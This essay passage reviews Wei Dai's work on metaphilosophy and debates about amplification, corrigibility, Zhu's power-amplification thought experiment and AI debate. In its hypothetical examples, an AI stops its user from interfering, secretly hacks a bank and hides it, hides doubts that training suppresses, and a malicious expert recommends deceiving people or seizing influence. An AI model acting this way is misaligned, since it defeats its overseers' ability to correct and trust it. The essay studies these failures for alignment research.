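One reader, greylag, suggested adding to the list that progress in AI might itself make some philosophical problems much easier, though he thought this was probably a special case of the fifth scenario. He mentioned the computer tournaments in which Robert Axelrod studied how cooperation can arise among selfish players. Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, replied that such examples hadn't made anything easier and had only shown more people what was already there.

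### Whether a good future needs the answers

William Saunders raised a more damaging question by distinguishing between solving philosophical problems well enough for "a pretty good future" and solving them so completely that people could produce the best possible one. Meeting the second standard might be very hard or even impossible while meeting the first is fairly easy. Dai's first premise is about a good future, so it holds only if meeting the first standard is hard too.

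Dai admitted there was a significant chance that people would get lucky and the first would turn out to be easy. But he thought it unwise to rely on luck when trying to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of losing most of what the future could be worth. He referred Saunders to two earlier posts. One, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), argues that the best future could be enormously better than a merely pleasant one. Our universe contains an astronomical amount of unused resources, but there may be other universes with far more. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists. If he is right, computers in much richer universes are probably running simulations of ours, and people inside a simulation might be able to affect the world outside it. For example, they might find a flaw in the software, or those running the simulation might kindly let them out.

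To see how much could depend on this, suppose a civilisation has a one in a billion chance of gaining control of a universe with a trillion times its own resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, the expected gain is

$$10^{-9} \times 10^{12} = 1000$$

times everything its own universe could offer. Dai didn't want anyone to attempt this now. He imagined that a superintelligent descendant of humanity would first work out whether it was a good idea. It could easily go wrong by overlooking the possibility, by miscalculating the expected value, or by misjudging how much the strange things in other universes matter. No experiment would reveal such a mistake. For this reason he wanted AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them.

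The calculation resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an unimaginably large reward in return. However unlikely he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough for the expected value to favour handing over the wallet. Dai wasn't sure whether his argument had the same flaw. He replied that he only wanted people to get into a position to work out the right thing to do, and wasn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger.

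Saunders accepted that Dai's position made more sense in this light. But he had been imagining a future in which humanity's descendants live happy lives and never affect another universe, and he still counted that as pretty good. The argument persuaded him that more work on philosophy could prevent a large loss of value, but not that efforts to reach a pretty good future were doomed without a great deal of philosophical progress. This seems right as far as other universes are concerned, because the argument from their size matters most to someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Dai attributed the concern to "the total utilitarian in me".

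Dai then asked about his other post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He saw few ways to protect people's values from corruption other than a lot more philosophical progress. Saunders didn't reply, but this answer is the stronger one because it also applies to Saunders's pleasant future. People who can't tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one could lose that future through a series of conversations. The case for the first premise therefore depends largely on how easily AI can corrupt people's values.

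### What Dai means by philosophy

Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them or when they have no established method for answering it. A chemist can find a liquid's boiling point by heating it and reading a thermometer, but nobody has a procedure for finding out whether a learning program deserves moral concern. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* similarly defines philosophy as "the study of confusing questions", and adds that success often produces a new field and takes the question out of philosophy. Economics came out of moral philosophy this way.

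Dai also described philosophy as an ability to cope with distributional shift. When people face an unfamiliar case, they sometimes feel confused and stop to reason about it, whereas a machine learning system typically gives an essentially random answer with full confidence.

One commenter thought a machine could also have something like this confusion. Suppose a program sees a coin land heads a thousand times and becomes nearly certain that it always will. If the coin then lands tails, the program spreads its belief over several possibilities, and it should stop betting heavily until it has seen more flips. But this program had allowed for other kinds of coin from the start. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai had considered a harder case, in which the program's starting assumptions about what is possible are wrong. An agent that only updates its probabilities and maximises expected utility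 can't discover this, however intelligent it is. People have discovered such errors. They began with no concept of probability, developed a theory of ideal belief and choice over several centuries, and then found reasons to think it was wrong or incomplete.

Dai found this success puzzling, because our ancestors could hardly have needed this ability to gather food or farm. He suggested that almost every kind of mind might have it, that evolution might have produced it as a side effect of something else, or that humans might have been lucky. He didn't know how to tell which was right. If almost every mind has the ability, an advanced AI will probably have it too, but if humans got it by luck, developers can't count on that.

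Dai thinks philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem but is very slow, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. People stopped using philosophy to answer individual questions about nature and instead used it to work out how science should proceed. They similarly used it to develop logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. Solving metaphilosophy would mean applying this strategy to philosophy itself.

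### A machine that can always change its answer

To explain why philosophy is so hard to check, Dai compared it to an unusual kind of computer. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writes down its answer and stops. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, described a general Turing machine that may go back and change what it has written. It may run forever and still count as having solved the problem, provided that it changes its output only a finite number of times and the last version is correct. If $a_t$ is the output after $t$ steps and $a^*$ is the right answer, the condition is

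$$\exists T\;\forall t \ge T:\quad a_t = a^*.$$

In words, there is some step $T$ after which the output is always right. The machine gives no sign when it reaches $T$.

Suppose someone wants to know how many of ten computer programs will eventually stop. No general method can settle this for every program. But a general Turing machine can run all ten side by side, write 0, and add one whenever a program stops. Say that three of them will stop, after 5 steps, 900 steps and 40 million steps:

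| Steps so far | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 1 | No |
| 900 | 2 | No |
| 39,999,999 | 2 | No |
| 40,000,000 | 3 | Yes |
| Any later number | 3 | Yes |

The wrong answer, 2, stays unchanged for almost 40 million steps and looks just as settled as the right one. Even after the output changes to 3, an observer can't be sure that a fourth program won't stop later.

A commenter on Dai's post gave an example of the same thing in philosophy. He wrote that philosophers agreed for about 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then found counterexamples. If you look at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, you form a true belief about the time and have a good reason for it, but you don't seem to know the time.

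The philosopher Kevin Kelly has studied methods whose answers have to change in this way. According to a commenter's summary of his work on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, someone reasoning inductively must change their mind several times before reaching the truth, and a good method keeps the number of changes as low as possible. This gives a way to compare two methods in theory, but someone using one of them still can't tell whether its current answer is final.

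Dai reasoned that if people had such a machine and no other way to solve their problems, they would try to find out how it works so they could make copies. If they failed, they would protect the one they had. For philosophy, protecting it means stopping technological progress or having AI follow simulated people in a safe environment. They could also train a program to imitate the machine from the outside, but they couldn't know whether the imitation would reach the same answers.

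### What a trained evaluator would leave out

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts to show what such training might miss. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate the ones they have, and what they read and think changes a hidden state that affects how they do both. In symbols, a philosopher's state $s_t$ influences which argument $x_t$ she comes up with. She gives it a score $E(x_t, s_t)$, and by the time she considers the next argument, her state has become $s_{t+1}$.

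Training a program to imitate the scores looks the most feasible. Researchers could collect thousands of arguments with people's ratings, fit a model $\hat{E}(x)$, and have a computer search for the arguments with the highest predicted ratings. Dai thought there was some chance this would work well, but he didn't see how anyone could be confident of it without understanding philosophy better.

Because the search replaces the way people come up with arguments, it may favour strange ones that exploit the model's errors, as with the ten million holiday options. Dai mentioned precautions against this but didn't rely on them. The commenter who raised Gettier's work also noted that philosophers are good at producing hypotheses but have few ways to rule them out, so a search that added thousands more would make the result depend even more on the evaluator.

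The other problem is that $\hat{E}(x)$ leaves out the changing state. Suppose researchers had trained the model on what philosophers wrote about knowledge before 1963, when Gettier published his counterexamples. It would have learned to rate elegant versions of the justified true belief theory highly. A human reader of Gettier's paper rejects that theory and becomes suspicious of similar ones. The model would go on rating them highly, because its training didn't cover how a new argument should change its standards.

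Developers could try to train the other two parts. Dai thought this would be very hard or impossible, because there are too few examples of people coming up with original arguments, and nobody can observe the hidden state.

Another commenter proposed building a series of better and better models of philosophical reasoning, then checking them against each other and against human reasoning they hadn't been given. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose actions that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai replied that this method could easily miss errors nobody knew to test for. The models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that people haven't discovered yet.

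### Whether metaphilosophy is easier than philosophy

Dai's preferred solution, solving metaphilosophy, may be harder than solving particular philosophical problems. One commenter wrote that nobody would expect much from someone who couldn't understand mathematics and turned to metamathematics instead. Another argued that people usually learn to do a thing long before they can automate it. For example, walking is much easier than programming a robot to walk. He expected that philosophers would first need good solutions to many particular problems. They might then notice that a few techniques had produced most of these solutions, and find reasons to trust those techniques on new problems. Those techniques would be the solution to metaphilosophy.

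Dai thought this was close to his own position, but he didn't accept that the particular solutions had to come first. He argued that an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision problem that its programmers barely understood. He also thought the comparison with walking proved little, because people already know how to do philosophy and are just very slow at it. Both replies leave open how long the work would take. Dai didn't expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before AGI arrived. He saw working on it as a small chance of a large benefit, and thought failed attempts would at least be some evidence that the problem is hard. Without such evidence, he didn't know how to persuade people to accept costly measures like stopping technological progress.

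### Whether philosophy answers questions at all

One reader of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* rejected Dai's whole description. In his view, philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking large ones into pieces small enough for a science to work on, but terrible at finding answers. A few did find answers, as with the invention of truth tables in logic, but most famous thought experiments pair a good question with an unsatisfactory solution. If this is correct, an AI that does philosophy perfectly would mainly produce better questions.

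Another commenter replied that philosophers propose answers all the time but fail to convince each other. Physics is better at reaching a temporary consensus, he wrote, but even Newton's laws lasted less than two centuries, and agreement is useless if the theory is wrong. There is also a selection effect, which readers had discussed under *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*. People stop calling a question philosophy once it has a definite answer, so the subject always seems to consist of failures. When someone there asked which fields had left philosophy in the last 150 years, the replies included psychology, mathematical logic and decision theory.

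The disagreement is partly about what counts as philosophy, which hardly matters for Dai's purposes. Even if philosophers only prepare questions for the sciences, someone still has to answer them, and no existing science could take over the question of what we owe a simulated creature. In the meantime, an AI would have to act on some answer, and even leaving the simulation running would be acting on one.

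### Whether there is a correct way to do philosophy

A commenter raised a more radical objection under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post in which Dai asked why almost nobody else worked on the subject. The commenter found it plausible that there is no correct metaphilosophy, just as there may be no right preferences, and that people simply reason however their prior beliefs and surroundings lead them to. AI developers would then have no correct metaphilosophy to discover. Dai called this "definitely a possibility", said he had considered it himself, and wished more people would study it.

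The commenter still thought some philosophy was better than other philosophy, and compared it to the algorithms that train neural networks. No single algorithm is best for every network, but some work much better than others on the problems people care about. Someone replied that this didn't remove the difficulty, because people need some philosophy to decide which problems they care about. The commenter was happy to call that choice arbitrary. But if an AI has to decide whether a species of simulated creatures lives or dies, its decision could depend on which problems and standards were chosen.

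Dai wanted a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, much as decision theory describes how people ought to choose. In the same discussion, he wrote that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Dai thinks they are wrong, but he can say so only if there is a standard that doesn't depend on what most philosophers accept. In 2010 he had suggested that such a standard seems to exist for rationality but is much harder to find in ethics. If that is right, the objection is most serious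 for the questions about value that worried him most.

One commenter thought people could improve their standards without an ultimate foundation. A theory of what is good and good philosophy depend on each other, but an early version of each can help produce a better version of the other, just as programmers use an old compiler to build a new one. Another commenter was content with an informal test, by which an answer is good if it still seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection. Either approach could suit a careful person with plenty of time, but neither gives a way to tell how much reflection is enough. An AI that people have corrupted or misled could also judge that its own answers pass the informal test.

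The absence of a correct method might even make the work more urgent. If a right way to do philosophy exists, a sufficiently capable AI might discover it after people have handed over control. Another reader, replying to the objection, argued that if there is no right way, people can't leave the matter to AI, because it would have no correct method to discover. They have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they delegate to agents smarter than themselves. The original commenter called this position reasonable but thought the first step was to buy more time.

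## Amplification: what happens when the human being copied is unreliable

People who hand decisions to an AI before they know which ways of reasoning they endorse will pass on whichever ones they happen to use. Amplification does this directly, because the same person answers every question in the tree and the next model learns to reproduce those answers.

### One question through the tree

In an invented example, Anna asks an amplified system whether she should move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. The person at the top of the tree, $H$, can't settle this in a few minutes and delegates three sub-questions: what the home costs, how much danger the father is in if he stays where he is, and how much his wish to stay should count. Copies of $H$ answer the first two well. The copy that receives the third divides it again, and a copy further down has to decide whether a wish matters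 if the person won't remember it tomorrow. $H$ has never thought hard about this and has always assumed it doesn't, so the copy says no.

That answer introduces the fault into the tree. The copy above would have given the same answer, so it has no reason to doubt it and reports that the father's wish has little weight. At the top, $H$ sees the cost and the danger, finds almost nothing to weigh against them, and recommends the home. A careful $H$ might first ask another branch to look for mistakes. But that branch is also made up of copies of $H$, which would catch an arithmetic error but miss the assumption they all share.

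Distillation then makes the fault harder to find. The new model trains on thousands of answers like this one and learns to discount the wishes of people with dementia without answering the sub-question. In the next round, $H$ uses this model as an assistant and asks it how a health ministry should divide its budget between home care and care homes. The assumption now affects a whole country, and it no longer appears as a separate step that someone could question.

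Good intentions in every part of the system wouldn't prevent this, and Christiano thought the system as a whole might still not be well-meaning. In the comments on Dai's 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he wrote that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". He hoped to show that each step of amplification preserves alignment, but said the argument wasn't trivial.

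Christiano's example was a person who tries to help a user by asking two sub-questions: what the user wants, and what behaviour is best according to those values. He thought the second was a bad question to ask even with a very good model of the user. A search for the best behaviour might produce a plan that includes stopping the user from interfering, because she might object that the system has misjudged her values. He would instead ask what to do given that these values are only a best guess, which leaves room to check with her. Similarly, $H$ should ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast together with the pros and cons of doing it that way.

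Dai and William Saunders both misread this example when Christiano first published it, and Dai guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers had too. Christiano replied that he couldn't have explained it much more clearly because he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. An overseer would have to get this right in every sub-question, but in 2018 nobody could write down instructions for doing so.

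### What several votes can and can't correct

People also make random slips, and in a large tree these add up. If an answer depends on 1,000 sub-answers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. Christiano's remedy was reliability amplification, in which several copies answer each question and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If three copies vote on each sub-question and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one sub-answer is wrong falls to about 0.3 per cent.

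The word "independent" matters a lot here. As an illustration, suppose a single copy is wrong on 10 per cent of questions. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong or all three are, which has probability

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028.$$

If $H$ instead has a blind spot covering 10 per cent of questions, all three copies are wrong on the same questions, so the vote is unanimous and the error rate stays at 10 per cent. The table also includes a case where most of the error comes from a blind spot and the rest from random slips.

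| Cause of the errors | One copy | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 10% | 2.8% |
| A blind spot covering 8% of questions, plus random slips | 10% | 8.1% |
| A blind spot only | 10% | 10% |

More voters wouldn't help in the last case. Voting could even do some harm, since an overseer who sees a thousand copies agree may mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

Dai asked how the system would recover from an error by $H$. Saunders suggested running several versions of a question in parallel, with different approaches or different random starting points. Dai then asked what would happen if the whole field of linguistics was wrong about some concept. Hiring several people to act as $H$ wouldn't help either, because they would all have learned the same mistake. Saunders agreed that randomness couldn't fix that kind of failure, and that recovering in the middle of a computation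 might mean reinventing linguistics.

He was more hopeful about correcting mistakes afterwards. If a customer sends back a bad translation, the system could start from the right answer and work down the tree, asking at each point which sub-answer would have to change. This resembles training a neural network by passing an error signal back through its layers. Dai doubted that it would work. Suppose the system had chosen between two meanings of an ambiguous sentence by using a large subtree for each to estimate how likely it was. If the system chose wrongly, the mistake could be anywhere in either subtree. A programmer debugging translation software can use her feeling for the language to tell whether an intermediate result makes sense, but nobody in the tree sees enough to do that.

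Christiano didn't expect to use such a mechanism. He would add the failure to a store of past experience and rely on the system to take it into account next time. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than make the same errors and then correct them.

All these methods of correction work only if someone notices that the final answer was wrong. Customers send back bad translations, but if Anna shares $H$'s assumption about her father's wishes, she will be satisfied with the advice, and the store of past experience will record it as a success.

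### Large inputs, small inputs

Some inputs, such as an argument built to exploit a weakness in a person's judgement, make that person fail every time. In October 2016 Christiano proposed security amplification to make such inputs harder to find. It divides a task so finely that each copy of $H$ sees only a short, simple message, which has much less room for an argument that could persuade someone of a false belief. Dai had previously pictured the overseer as a simulated person with a whole day to think, and Christiano hadn't objected.

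*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* discusses a drawback of this protection. Dai took up Christiano's example of translation. Much of an expert translator's knowledge is stored in the connections of her brain rather than in a list of rules, and she can use it only when she sees a sentence in context. If the system cuts the sentence into small pieces and gives each piece to a separate copy of her, no copy can use this knowledge. Saunders explained that a copy who sees a single word can list its possible meanings and imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous, but can't know whether any of them is the sentence at hand. Shown only the word "bank", for example, she can think of rivers and savings accounts but can't choose between them.

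Dai thought the ability to help someone was stored in the same way. He tried to describe how he helps someone while keeping them in control. He builds a model of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for an action that balances the stated request, the person's values and, above all, their control over what happens. He couldn't say how he did most of this. A system that divided the work into small pieces would lose this ability, just as it loses the translator's.

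An overseer who sees large inputs can use everything he knows, but a large input can also corrupt him, and the system then learns from a corrupted person. An overseer who sees only small inputs is safer, but he takes words too literally, has no independent sense of what the user needs, and may not even notice that a request is ambiguous.

Christiano had already accepted that small inputs mean losing some abilities. He called the result an impoverished overseer, "only able to respond to the billion most common queries". A vocabulary of 32,000 words gives about a billion ordered pairs of words. Dai thought such an overseer probably no longer knows enough about being helpful.

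Saunders saw this more as a trade-off. With more information, the people in the tree could be competent but might start to pursue harmful ends. With very restricted questions, they might be well-meaning but not very useful. He didn't know whether some middle setting would be good enough on both counts. When another reader asked Dai at what size an input becomes dangerous, nobody in the discussion gave a figure. The dilemma is therefore a reason to doubt the method, not a proof that it must fail. It is most worrying for moral questions. Judging what somebody owes her father may require considering a whole life, and a long, moving account of a life is also a good way to manipulate the person judging.

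### Learning from outside sources

Christiano replied that the system needn't get all its knowledge from $H$. An amplified system could read texts, search databases and consult human experts, then store what it learned in a usable form. It would still have to weigh each source's benefits against its risks, so the danger wouldn't disappear, but he hoped this approach would at least separate the danger from the problem of training the system.

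Dai objected that if the people in the tree do little more than carry out literal instructions, it isn't clear why the system should learn through them rather than by ordinary machine learning. Dai also argued that the same dilemma applies to the outside experts. If the system asks an expert large questions, it may corrupt her and learn from the corrupted version, but if it asks small ones, it won't get the information it needs.

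Dai and Christiano then discussed how a tree might learn to understand a sentence. Dai chose a 20-word sentence about a class in which some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. Christiano had $H$ try every way of cutting it in two, ask for plausible meanings of each half, and then ask which pairs of meanings make sense together. Cutting after "class" separates a phrase about certain children from a phrase about being unable to sit still, which gives the obvious reading. Christiano thought Dai had a second reading in mind, in which undisciplined children tended to be restless. To find that one, the tree would have to go much deeper, perhaps by searching a large database for similar phrases.

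A 20-word passage can first be cut in 19 places, and there are about 1.8 billion ways to keep cutting until only single words remain. This didn't trouble Christiano, because nobody would run the whole tree, and the trained model only has to imitate the tree's answers. He did accept that learning to answer all the sub-questions must not be much harder than learning the original task.

Dai thought translation might exceed that limit. Machine learning systems had learned to translate from pairs of sentences, but as far as he knew none had learned to apply linguistics, which Christiano's tree seemed to require. He also gave an example from chemistry, where a program can learn to predict a property of a molecule directly from measurements, but a tree that worked from the physics would have to simulate quantum mechanics, or even discover it. Christiano answered that the tree only had to find whatever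 pattern the ordinary program uses. Sometimes nobody would be able to see why the pattern worked, and the system would then need a separate argument that relying on it was safe.

This answer is harder to apply to the care home. A system could find patterns in what people have written about dementia, but the writers may have made the same mistake as $H$.

### Slow algorithms and well-trained overseers

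Saunders pointed out that the limits on $H$ apply only while he is answering, and that developers could spend as long as they liked preparing him beforehand. They could train him in AI safety, write a manual on how dividing a request can lead to misunderstandings, and test him with questions designed to make him fail. A copy of $H$ with 15 minutes and a small input would then benefit from years of work by a community of researchers.

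Dai asked what such a manual could contain. If $H$ can't use his natural ability to understand people, he can only follow the steps in the manual, and the copies become "human transistors" that carry out a computation without understanding it. Anyone who could write those steps could give them to a computer instead.

Christiano had two answers, and he thought the first was more important. Someone might write an algorithm that is safe and correct but far too slow to run, for instance because its running time doubles with each additional word. Amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete with other AI by training a model to imitate what it would produce. The second answer was that people working on small inputs can still do much more than a hand-written program.

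Dai observed that the slow algorithm would not need a human overseer. Christiano agreed, and thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that things would go this way if amplification worked. Someone would still have to write the algorithm and decide that its standards of reasoning were correct, so a fault in that person's philosophy could enter there. Christiano thought that a successful system would have to be able to defer most such questions, and that the useful work was closer to metaphilosophy than to decision theory.

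### What the starting point has to be able to do

Part of the disagreement came from the word "corrigible". Dai had assumed that a corrigible AI must understand its user about as well as a person would. In his example, he asks an AI to make him money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence. He said the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the theft so that its user couldn't correct it. Dai decided he had seriously misunderstood the term and added a note to his post. Christiano still called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work.

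Christiano hoped for a small core of reasoning that never starts working against its users as it grows, and that gets better with each round at things like understanding the user and noticing ambiguity. He didn't expect the system to be good at understanding people from the start. If such a core exists, the impoverished overseer is only a starting point. He granted that even then an important question would remain: "Can we avoid value drift over the process of deliberation?"

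Dai wasn't sure that the growth would go well either. People inherit and learn a sense of what others value, and they have some way of revising it that nobody understands. The system would start with neither and have to improvise a method, which might serve users badly at first. Later, the system might make the method worse while trying to improve it, improve it too slowly, or settle on the wrong one without detecting the mistake. Dai considered these separate risks, so good early results wouldn't be much evidence about later ones.

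Christiano replied that by this reasoning there were thousands of risks, one for each human ability, such as negotiating treaties or making laws, that might fail to carry over to machines. Dai answered that a system could replace many of those abilities by planning ahead or learning from history. But it can't plan well without knowing what is valuable, and it can't judge its own methods without some competence in philosophy, so a weakness in either would affect almost everything else.

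Christiano accepted that moral progress might slow relative to other kinds of progress because people hadn't found a way to automate it. He was aiming for an AI that could discuss this risk sensibly with its users and act reasonably given its limits. If it couldn't answer a philosophical question, it could admit ignorance or leave the question to some other process. Dai pointed out that the AI must first recognise that it doesn't know. In Anna's case, no copy of $H$ in the tree recognises its ignorance, because every copy is confident that a forgotten wish doesn't count. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but he saw no reason to predict systematic overconfidence. He thought a system that behaved reasonably in the short term would already have to be good at avoiding catastrophic overconfidence.

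Training itself might make this harder. A later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, describes how an AI trained to align with people might suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should. It might also conclude that being certain about this is a mistake, and hide that conclusion. Amplification would not prevent either outcome if the overseers rewarded confident agreement with their own values.

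### Zhu's thought experiment

Zhu's April 2018 post is about the same worry on a much larger scale. He imagined a button that makes any person you name a million billion times more powerful, with faster thought, greater intelligence and enough resources to overpower everyone else. Some choices would be obviously dangerous, such as an angsty teenager who might kill everybody, but Zhu was uneasy about amplifying almost anyone, including people who care about humanity's future.

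He thought an amplified person might fall into an epistemic pit, where she reaches a badly wrong conclusion and takes an enormously long time to abandon it, or never does. Humanity has perhaps avoided permanent pits because no single ideology has ever taken over the world. Someone with absolute power has less reason to listen to people who disagree with her. She might also do something irreversible before she understands the danger, such as starting a genocide or building a superintelligent AI carelessly.

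Zhu called the ability to avoid these failures metaphilosophical competence. It includes understanding how philosophical reasoning works, arriving at true beliefs fairly quickly, and appreciating how hard it is to do good without causing a catastrophe. He thought an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would also need this competence before building a more powerful successor, because otherwise the successor might ruin the original AI's plans.

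Someone who knows that she lacks this competence may still make an irreversible mistake. She could plan to do nothing with her new power except study until she is ready, but Zhu wasn't sure that this plan makes sense outside a safe and stable place. If a nuclear war threatens or somebody releases a synthetic virus while she is studying, she has to act before she has worked out how to act well. She might build a powerful AI, for example, and that may be the mistake she was trying to avoid.

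Zhu tentatively guessed that fewer than 100 living people, and possibly none, would have a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe if amplified. One commenter found this hard to believe, and thought that more than 1 per cent of people (about 76 million in 2018) would use the power to let the world go on debating as it does now. The commenter argued that if Zhu trusted the world's present way of reaching conclusions, an amplified person would only need enough respect for it to leave it alone. If he didn't trust it, he had less reason to think that amplifying someone would make things worse.

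Zhu answered that he was pessimistic about the world as it is, and would probably prefer to empower the hundredth-best person. He expected that empowering someone further down the list would leave the world stuck in a bad state. He thought that if any religious leader gained such power, the world would more likely than not stay religious forever. Another commenter suggested a five-minute lecture on the danger of fixing one's values too early, and Zhu replied that people had already tried such lectures on the dangers of superintelligence.

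The commenter's 1 per cent seems more plausible than Zhu's 100 people if the task is only to avoid doing anything drastic. But a system that millions of people consult can't easily leave the world alone, because it has to answer both Anna and the ministry. An amplification tree also doesn't let the person in it grow older, meet opponents or hand over to the next generation unless somebody designs it to.

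### Universality

Christiano's answer to worries like Zhu's relied on universality. A person or system is universal if it starts with enough competence to reach any conclusion by reflecting further. On this view, $H$ can be wrong about dementia today as long as he can ask whether he is right, think of considerations on both sides, and recognise a better view when he meets one. With a large enough tree, he can do far more of this than he could in one lifetime.

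This is a good reply to the claim that $H$ must already know the answers. In Anna's case, one copy could ask why a forgotten wish shouldn't count. Another could point out that people keep promises to the dead, who don't remember their wishes either. If the copies take this seriously, they may give up the original assumption.

However, universality means only that $H$ could reach the better view. Someone in an epistemic pit may be able to think every thought that would lead him out and still never pursue them, because by his present standards they aren't worth the time. Dai also noted in the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that nobody yet knew whether people working on small inputs, as $H$ does inside the tree, are universal. Even if they are, he added, some abilities may need many more rounds of amplification than others. A system could then be highly capable at engineering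 while its moral judgement was still at an early stage, and people would have good reasons to start using it.

Zhu proposed a more modest standard in the same discussion. If $A$ is a person and $S$ is the system helping her, $S$ should recognise almost every action that she would consider high-impact:

$$P(S \text{ flags an action} \mid A \text{ would consider it high-impact}) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

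where $\varepsilon$ is small. It can then check with her before doing anything serious. Zhu thought that even this would be hard to learn without thinking much as she does. He described an awkward friend who carried slips of paper with clever replies on dates and read from them when he was stuck. It is easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but hard to explain what was wrong with them so that he avoids every similar mistake. Zhu feared that judgement would become badly distorted if it had to pass through a great many well-meaning assistants like this.

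Christiano thought the examples showed only that people know many things they can't put into words. An AI doesn't need much philosophy to see that a binding agreement covering all its future behaviour is a big deal, even if working out which agreements are good would take great sophistication. It can recognise high stakes from simple signs, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses a lot of resources. He expected catastrophic mistakes by a well-meaning AI to be quite rare, while Zhu seemed to expect them to be common, and neither had evidence about how often they would happen.

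Christiano's signs would probably identify a treaty or a war as high-impact. They are less useful when the person doesn't see what is at stake, and Zhu admitted that people are often wrong about what is high-impact. A system that met his standard perfectly would copy that fault. If $A$ doesn't think it is serious to run a simulation full of suffering creatures, $S$ has no reason to ask her about it.

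### Experiments with divided tasks

Dai said he was uncertain enough to want experiments. He sent his post to Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that was studying whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts, an approach called factored cognition. The amplification paper had used a program in place of $H$, but Ought kept real people in the tree. Saunders also wanted to test the dispute this way, and thought the results might show whether reliable oversight on small inputs was possible.

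One reader proposed a direct test in which a malicious expert would recommend actions to an agent in a simulated world, including some actions meant to deceive people or seize influence. People who each saw only a small piece, without any context, would have to detect every bad recommendation. Nobody had plans to run the test at the time. A reply distinguished it from factored evaluation, in which a second expert looks for flaws and points them out, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

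Christiano wanted experiments to show how complex tasks break into simpler ones and where a harmful search might arise. He thought that if his approach succeeded, all significant uncertainties could be resolved before powerful AI existed. Dai was less sure, because he expected that seeing whether a system had learned to understand its users would take more amplification than a project like Ought could provide.

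Even a larger experiment couldn't score a tree's advice to Anna in the way the reader proposed, because the experimenters might share $H$'s assumption about her father's wish. In the malicious expert's case, they would know which recommendations were bad because they design the simulated world.

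## Debate: whether a human judge can settle philosophical arguments

Nobody in Anna's amplification tree questioned the assumption about her father's wish, because every copy of $H$ shared it. Debate adds a participant with a reason to question it. If one AI advises her to move him into a care home, a second AI can win by finding a flaw in that advice, for example by asking why his wish should stop counting once he has forgotten it. Anna only has to recognise that the objection is a good one, which is usually easier than thinking of it herself.

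### What a limited judge can settle in theory

The analogy between debate and complexity theory relies on a series of problem classes. Roughly, P contains the problems a program can solve quickly. NP contains those whose solutions a program can check quickly, although finding one may take far longer, as with a giant sudoku. Each higher level of the polynomial hierarchy allows a fixed number of further turns for objections and replies, but in PSPACE the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

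Irving and colleagues compared training an AI on examples of correct answers to the complexity class P, and ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a person only has to recognise a good answer, to NP. They hoped that debate could handle much harder problems, and one of their examples was counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test a single number, but has no time to test them all. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

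| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. With a billion numbers, they would need only about 30 halvings.

Irving and colleagues proved that for each problem in PSPACE, someone can choose a fast judge specific to that problem for which perfect play leads to the right answer. For primes, the judge is a program that always tests a number correctly. Nobody can choose a person in this way, and nobody has written a test for whether a forgotten wish counts. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem is therefore about programs, and Irving and colleagues said themselves that it is only an analogy for people. *(When) Is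 Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise calls the link with PSPACE a "promising analogy".

### Whether a philosophical debate ever ends

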